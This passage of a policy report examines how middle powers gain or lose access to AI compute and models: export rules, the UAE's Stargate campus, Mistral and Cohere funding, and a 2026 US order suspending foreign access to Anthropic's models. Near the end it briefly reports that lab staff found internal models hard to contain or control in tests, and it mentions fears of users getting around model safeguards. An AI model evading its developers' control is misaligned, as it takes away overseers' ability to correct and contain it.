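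*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, although they are the hardest suppliers to replace. Canada, New Zealand and all African and Latin American countries were also absent.

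Membership does not guarantee access to chips. BIS (2026) announced the new export rule on the same day that Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore's government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used it to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

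Washington may also expect loyalty in return. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter that would warn governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no ties to China. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

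### Countries without AI data centres

Export limits matter little to a country that has no data centre in which to put the chips. Researchers at Oxford University tried to find out how many countries are in that position. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips for rent and which models of chip they offered. They then sorted countries into three classes:

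- **Compute North:** countries with chips powerful enough to train advanced models.
- **Compute South:** countries with older or weaker chips, better suited to inference.
- **Compute Desert:** countries where these companies offered no AI chips at all.

A country could be in the first class without having the best chips. China had many sites, but the cloud companies offered H100s only in other countries, as expected under the export controls.

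The same team extended the work to nine companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, with data from the end of 2024. The New York Times reported the results in June 2025. Only 32 countries had AI computing hubs run by these companies, and more than 150 had none. American companies ran 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, so American and Chinese companies together ran 95 percent of the total. Africa and South America had very few hubs.

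The method counts only what cloud companies advertise to customers, so it misses private sites such as Colossus and government supercomputers. It also counts places rather than chips, so a small hub counts the same as a huge one. A country in the "desert" may still have some AI chips in a university or a company. The count is nearly two years old, and several countries have started projects since.

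These projects are often small. In 2025 the African company Cassava announced plans for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The combined 15,000 chips would have been less than a third of the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule allowed each of the five countries under ordinary licences. Dropping the rule did not change the obstacles these countries face, which are the cost of chips and reliable electricity and a shortage of customers who can pay.

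### Choices in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia

The easiest choice is to rent chips over the internet. A company in Nairobi can use chips in Europe and pay only for the hours it needs. This is usually cheaper than building a data centre that would stand idle for much of the day. But the company has to pay in foreign currency, the connection may be slow, and the data fall under another country's laws. The provider or its government can also end the service.

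A country can instead invite a foreign company to build a data centre. This brings construction work and may improve connections for local users, but the owner still decides who uses the chips. Malaysia and Thailand prospered by serving both American and Chinese customers, which the November rule makes much harder.

Chinese chips are a third option, though so far a limited one. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within a day. BIS had warned that month that using Ascend chips could break American export law. Huawei also has few chips to spare, and computing on them costs far more than on Nvidia's. A government might still pay more for chips that Washington cannot withhold, but it would rely on Beijing for spare parts and software.

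Chinese open-weight models are better value. Brookings describes the best of them as near-frontier and very cheap to obtain. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s. One server can handle only a limited number of users, but a ministry or university could afford it, and nobody could switch the model off remotely.

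Local developers already adapt such models. Singapore's national programme built a version of its SEA-LION model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and a group led by a Chilean research centre built Latam-GPT on Meta's Llama. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. But the original developer may have built in biases or weaknesses that are hard to find.

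### Whether swing states gain by brokering

Tran (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries between the two blocs can turn their position into influence. She calls them "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model produces its answers, and developers and governments have reasons to keep details secret, so she reasons that trust has to come from audits, certificates and other procedures. Since the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's systems, a capable third country could certify systems or make the two sides' rules compatible.

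Each country does this differently. South Korea delays commitments and keeps ties with both sides. Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects and writes rules that others can adopt. India uses summits and its standing among developing countries to change what governments discuss. For example, the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi gave more weight to development.

Events since early 2025 support only part of this. South Korea's hedging won Samsung and SK Hynix nearly three years of waivers for their Chinese factories, which gave them time to adjust, but Washington withdrew the waivers in 2025. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the first group of the Diffusion Rule as partial protection, but that status lapsed with the rule before it had any practical effect.

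Singapore is a harder case for the argument. Its openness to both American and Chinese companies made it a useful go-between but also made American officials worry about diversion. India's diplomacy is probably not why it escaped the November licence requirement, since Kenya also escaped it and had not brokered anything between the two powers.

Tran gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting a swing state's audit of the other's AI systems, which is the evidence the theory would most need. She describes the study as an initial exploration of three selected cases and does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage. Her definition also requires substantial technical capacity, so most of the 150 countries without AI hubs would not qualify.

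Countries could still gain more room for manoeuvre if the United States and China compete for members. Kazakhstan has signed Pax Silica and joined China's new AI organisation, and so far it remains in both. If the State Department sends its letter, Kazakhstan may have to choose between them, or it may find out what each side will offer it to stay.

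## The United Arab Emirates, France and Canada as hosts and model builders

The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, a choice Kazakhstan may also face. It makes none of the chip industry's essential products, but it could offer money, energy and a government willing to side with Washington. France and Canada instead backed companies that train models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. All three countries still rely on American processors, but they differ in who owns the processors, who runs them and who trains the models.

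### The terms of Stargate UAE

The project dates from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States, under a new agreement between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the state's.

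The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is close to the cost of Colossus 2, which is about the same size. The full campus would have two and a half times the capacity forecast in Europe 2031 for all of Europe at the end of 2026. It could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

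In return, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. G42 began selling its Chinese holdings and removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and would tighten its rules against passing chips on to others. If the UAE keeps that promise, the campus cannot reduce the absolute American lead in compute, because the UAE will fund at least one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt it builds in Abu Dhabi.

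Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered far fewer chips, the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same quantity as Saudi Arabia's Humain. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them need about 68 megawatts, a third of the first two buildings' capacity. American companies can import chips under their own licences, and by November 2025 Microsoft had permission to install the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s in its Emirati data centres.

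### Construction and control of the site

Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that engineers now have to test the facility before it enters service, and that preparations for the next phase have begun. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. The partners had planned to bring them online in 2026, which leaves about three weeks.

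Under a plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds Stargate UAE while OpenAI and Oracle operate it. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would run the campus's data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them. The UAE has the land, buildings and power supply, and G42 can own some of the chips. OpenAI's models remain closed, so hosting them does not give G42 the right to copy or alter the weights. The Emirati government could seize the machines, but it would lose the operators, the models and any further chip licences.

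The war with Iran has also shown that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

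Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising them. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The changes would make the system harder to destroy but would probably raise its cost. Reuters could not determine how much they would add to the cost or how long they would take.

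### Mistral's funding and compute

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names South Korea's Samsung as the lead investor. ASML led the previous round, so Mistral's last two lead investors each hold a chokepoint, ASML in lithography and Samsung in memory. The French state takes part through its investment bank, Bpifrance. Luxembourg and several American investors, including Nvidia, have also bought stakes.

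Mistral has much less compute than the American developers. In March it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). If these are all GB300s, each with the compute of about two and a half H100s, together they equal about 35,000 H100s, or about 3 percent of Colossus 2.

That is still enough to train a large model. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, which is typical for big training runs, these chips would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve weeks. Mistral would then pass Schwab and colleagues' threshold for a frontier developer on hardware it has already financed, but it would still be well behind companies with far more chips.

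*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August Mistral had sold multi-year shares in 1 gigawatt of planned compute. The buyers include ASML, the aviation software company Amadeus, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. A gigawatt is roughly thirty times the power that the 13,800 chips need. Advance sales make such a project easier to finance, but they commit much of the capacity to customers rather than to training Mistral's own models.

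In July, Microsoft also agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). This reverses the arrangement in Abu Dhabi, since a European company will own the compute and an American one will rent it, though the processors come from the United States in both cases.

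### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada has bought its way in more directly. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in stages. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the company's commitments:

- It will keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada.
- It will create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030.
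- It will commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030.
- It will invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

*Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Carney made the announcement on the first day of a summit with the European Union, as part of an effort to build an alliance of middle powers that depends less on the United States.

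Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the investment is part of a funding round that Cohere hopes will reach C$7 billion and value it at C$35.7 billion. At that valuation, Canada's full contribution would buy about 4.5 percent of the company, which would give it a share of any profits but far from control. Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, leads the round with $600 million, and Nvidia is investing again.

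Cohere's promised spending on compute comes to about US$1.2 billion. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, that would buy the equivalent of 37,000 H100s. This is close to what Mistral financed in March, but Cohere's spending is spread over four years. Ottawa had already offered Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024 for compute at a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Cohere does not intend to design its own chips (Nichols 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*). That is a sensible saving for a company of its size, but it leaves Cohere reliant on outside suppliers.

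In September, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known developer of language models. If regulators approve the merger, Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees.

### Distance from the frontier

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, published in October 2026, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Mistral's newest model, Large 4, scored 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of French press coverage. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, which widened Mistral's gap to the top American model from 33 points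 to 40.

Large 4 had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. About a dozen models with open or soon-to-be-open weights scored 12 to 16 points lower on the new version, while Opus 5.5 stayed level. Most of the new index relies on private questions or hidden answers, so the older, public tests may have overstated the ability of models whose developers had trained on similar material. The new version also has harder tasks, which could separate strong models from weaker ones even if no developer had trained on such material.

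On the older index, Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the model still trailed open models from four Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis also tests Cohere's models, so if Large 4 was the best from any third country, Cohere's scored lower. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Cohere's Command A+ among the quickest to start answering, a speed advantage that businesses value but the index does not measure.

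Mistral says it will use its new money to expand frontier research, and Large 4, with a trillion parameters, is a serious attempt to train a large model. But its income comes from businesses. It counts more than 125 large companies as customers and offers them a "sovereign AI layer", meaning control over their data, models, compute and finished systems. Customers such as banks may want that control even if they don't need the best model in the world.

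Cohere has specialised further, building models for businesses and governments more than for consumers, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). The strategy is working commercially. Recurring revenue rose by more than 165 percent in a year, and the number of customers grew twentyfold to 300. But Cohere also wants to take on the American and Chinese giants, according to Trinh's *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (2026), and Carney's government expects its investment to produce far more advanced models. Even the whole C$7 billion, about US$5 billion, is less than 1 percent of what Carnegie expects the largest American companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

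### Chatham House's four routes

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) sets out four routes to greater control over AI.

| Route | What the state does | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one or two parts of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | It must guess which parts will matter and keep foreign buyers from acquiring its best companies |
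| Align | Commits to one leading power's technology | United Arab Emirates | It has little room to change course if its patron's priorities shift |
| Share | Pools money, compute and rules with other states | European Union, with Mistral and Cohere as possible cases | It needs partners that trust each other, and still cannot match the leading powers' scale |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries and builds its own systems for critical uses | Japan, Singapore | It needs a lot of expertise and may arouse suspicion on all sides |

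Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal, because the country used its capital and energy to win good terms. But it warns that aligning with one leading power is a bet that the power will remain "both willing and able" to provide access over the long term. It advises governments to write down each side's obligations, the access guaranteed and when either side may suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough engineers of their own to evaluate foreign systems.

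The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres came weeks after the paper first appeared. They are relevant to the word "able", because an American company may want to serve the Gulf but be unable to keep its buildings safe. The more familiar worry is about willingness, since Emirati purchases need American licences under the November 2026 rule and Washington could stop the next delivery without changing the law. A country such as Australia would face the same question if it hosted training for American developers.

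France and Canada fit the sharing route only loosely. Chatham House says Mistral and Cohere could combine national backing with work across borders, the way Airbus grew out of several countries' aircraft industries. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is a step in that direction, but its owners are mostly private investors, and Canada negotiated its conditions alone. Mistral's investors are even more international, but no group of governments decides what it builds. Both governments are arguably also hedging, since businesses in their countries still buy American models and cloud services.

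In 2025 the UAE's investment fund MGX joined Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia to plan a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. The campus would give the UAE a small hedge of its own through a stake in European compute, though it would again use American chips.

### What each country can now decide

Canada has gained the most specific power, because it pays in stages and can withhold money if Cohere moves its headquarters or neglects its promises on jobs and compute. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain, and Canada's headquarters condition should make a similar loss less likely. None of the published commitments gives the Canadian government a say over which models Cohere trains or when it releases them.

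France can have a domestic company, Mistral, adapt a large model to its needs and run it on French soil, with the weights under French control. It could have done some of this with a Chinese open model, and the best of those score higher than Mistral's. But Mistral is subject to French law, knows how it trained the model and can produce the next version. A defence ministry may well accept lower performance in return for those advantages. The French government can also block foreign takeovers of sensitive technology companies, although it does not direct Mistral's research.

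The UAE has gained more capacity than authority. It can choose where to build, how to protect the sites and how much electricity to allocate to them. If the cluster works as planned, Emirati agencies and companies will have enough computing power nearby to use advanced models widely. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, describes this as one of the cluster's purposes. But the country has given up the freedom to develop AI with Chinese partners, and it has no known vote on OpenAI's models. It has less control over models than France does.

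### If American chips stopped arriving

If new deliveries stopped, the chips already in use would still work. Mistral's 13,800 chips would fill 1,725 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a compressed trillion-parameter model. France could keep providing AI to essential public services for several years, as long as it could find spare parts and maintain the software.

Research would suffer much sooner. At the current rate of growth, the largest single site would have eleven times as much compute in two years. If Mistral bought nothing more in that time, its compute would fall from about 3 percent of that at one of today's largest sites to about 0.3 percent of that at a comparable site two years later. Mistral would also have to tell its customers that it could not deliver the gigawatt they had paid towards. AMD and Google, the most obvious alternatives to Nvidia, are also American.

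Canada would be in a similar position but with less compute, because most of what Cohere has promised does not exist yet. Cohere's customers could keep running models on their own servers. But where Cohere relies on an American cloud company, the US government could interrupt its work without waiting for old chips to wear out.

In the UAE, the outcome would depend on whether the operators, OpenAI and Oracle, stayed. If they stayed and only chip deliveries stopped, the first 200 megawatts could keep running on whatever chips the partners had installed, but the later phases would have none. If they left, G42 would have to run open models on its own chips. The UAE has developers who could do this, including the state-backed team behind the Falcon models. But its promise to cut AI ties with China would make it harder to turn to Huawei for more chips.

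## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

Users of a closed model can lose access at once because the developer keeps the weights, whereas a country that stopped receiving American chips could keep using the ones it had. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September.

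### Early access under Project Glasswing

Anthropic was already limiting who could use its strongest models. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access.

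Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that Japan's three largest banks would get access around the end of May, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably told them so at a meeting in Japan. If that is right, the US government was involved in decisions about foreign access weeks before the June order.

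On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It chose them largely by how much damage an attack on them could do, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was its first offer to any EU agency according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

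### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time. The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and misuse its cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including the company's own employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have faced financial and civil penalties if it had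 not complied.

Anthropic obeyed but objected that the problem was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It also argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but it later reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the original and the revised safeguards and found them extremely strong.

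On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without any export order.

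The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises designated US government partners expanded early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

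### How access to a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that wider public rules often follow. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas this one required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

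Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, or a "deemed export", even if it happens in an office in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could also cover indirect use, such as a company's sales software automatically sending a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

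To apply this rule to Anthropic, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology and treat answering a request over the internet as releasing that technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds both steps new. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 covered model weights, which foreign users of a closed model never receive.

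The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on that advice since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors do not think the department already has it.

Lutnick cited a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about its use by such services, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to users in every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the government withdrew the order within three weeks, a court may never have to decide whether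 it was lawful. In that case, companies would have to assume that Washington could issue a similar order again.

### Who got access back first

The first foreigners to regain access to Mythos 5 worked for American organisations. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted foreign staff at the listed institutions and at Anthropic. The British government had no access, even though a British engineer at a listed American company could use the model.

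Anthropic restored Fable 5 everywhere on 1 July, so no allied country got it back before the others. American customers had lost it for just as long as foreign ones. Americans and foreigners differed in their access to Mythos 5, which still went only to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the US government discussed international partners.

ENISA's case shows how long that could take. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts the agency among the users that the order cut off. But the European Commission said on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), so ENISA had been promised access but did not yet have it when the order came. It began testing Mythos 5 in early September, about ten weeks after the first American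 institutions got the model back. Other foreign partners may have gotten access sooner, since ENISA and Anthropic spent months negotiating the terms.

By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version, as Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not receive the new version. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it before launch either, although comparable American organisations did, according to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. The institute's earlier tests had been useful, showing in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, in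 three of ten attempts.

Anthropic did not explain the decision, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. One omission is weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. But the omission shows that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, because no law requires American developers to submit their models to it.

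In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access, matched to the work a security team does. Existing members moved to the Specialized Access tier. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and future models, so a team that qualifies should no longer be left with an old version unless the US government intervenes.

### Reactions in allied capitals

The government of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Five Eyes membership did not exempt Britain, Australia or Canada. The Diffusion Rule would have put all three in the most favoured group for chips, but the June order had no groups and applied to a British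 hospital in the same way as to a Chinese company.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He did not blame Washington. Four months later his government promised to invest in Cohere.

The G7 summit in Évian, France, began within days of the order. Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", and India's Narendra Modi asked for broad access, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also discussed a compromise with other leaders and the heads of AI companies, under which "trusted partners"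 could use the most advanced models. This would help France if it were one of the partners, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that it would also increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

Washington could distrust even governments with close ties to it. American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to an organisation too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. In July, delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul and asked the US government to inform them earlier before taking similar steps (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

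Allied lobbying probably had less effect than Anthropic's own negotiations. Lutnick's letters cited progress in daily talks with the company and its commitments, and Trump softened his position after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit. More than 170 technology executives had also signed a letter against the order, arguing that it deprived defenders of their best tools. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order treated allies as adversaries and undermined the government's own plan to export American AI. That concern may have influenced officials who wanted to sell the full American AI package abroad.

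### What a country could have used instead

For most work, the easiest substitute was Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, but The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and researchers lost tools they had built on it. Some of them may have had software that automatically switches to the newest model, which Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check for.

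Cybersecurity teams lost more, because they had no equal substitute for Mythos 5. Some Glasswing members could keep using the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Foreigners also benefit when American partners fix flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers and the Linux operating system, but nobody in the United States was likely to check the private code of a Dutch power company. Still, a few weeks' delay did limited harm, because Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic thought the bottleneck was fixing flaws rather than finding them.

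All these substitutes except open-weight models depend on the same government's permission. The best open models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

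The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put it at six to seven months in October. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated five to seven months in June. By Epoch AI's estimate, open models in mid-October were roughly as capable in cybersecurity as closed models had been in March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. A country that lost access to Mythos in April would have had to wait until about October for a comparable model it could run itself.

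An open model keeps working after a cut-off, but it does not improve. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lag means that the best closed models can manage software tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open models can. If new open models stopped appearing and a country kept using its last one, the ratio would rise to nearly 6 after six months and 18 after a year. If the doubling time were twice as long, the ratio would still be about 4 after a year.

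How much this matters depends on the task. A model that translates documents well today will do so just as well next year, but a model used to defend a bank has to find flaws before attackers do, and attackers may have newer models. Weights already held therefore lose value fastest in cybersecurity, where the June order did the most harm. Newer open models would have to come mainly from Chinese companies, and Beijing could press them to stop publishing.

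Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain run advanced models on its own computers as protection against a "foreign kill switch", instead of trying to build a frontier model. They also want governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other, since a contract with Anthropic would not have bound the Commerce Department. The two measures work best together, because local models can keep services running during a dispute of weeks or months but will become outdated, and a guarantee provides access to newer models if the other side honours it.

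### Models that the labs keep for themselves

AI companies may never release their strongest models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

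If the companies did this, foreign countries could have the same access as American customers and still be excluded, because users in Sydney and San Francisco would both have weaker models than the developers. Raschka's three-month lag would also understate the distance from the frontier, because it measures how far open models trail the closed models that customers can buy.

The US government would probably know more than other governments about a model that a company held back. Anthropic's June commitments give it access before a broad release, although it is less clear how they would apply to a model the company never planned to release. Allied testers might see nothing, as in *AI 2027*. Their governments would have no export order to challenge, and they would have trouble arguing for wider access, since the company could be holding the model back because it is dangerous to everyone.

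### Early warning about weaknesses in encryption

A country can also lack access to what a model has discovered. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, which protects data such as bank transfers and private messages. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

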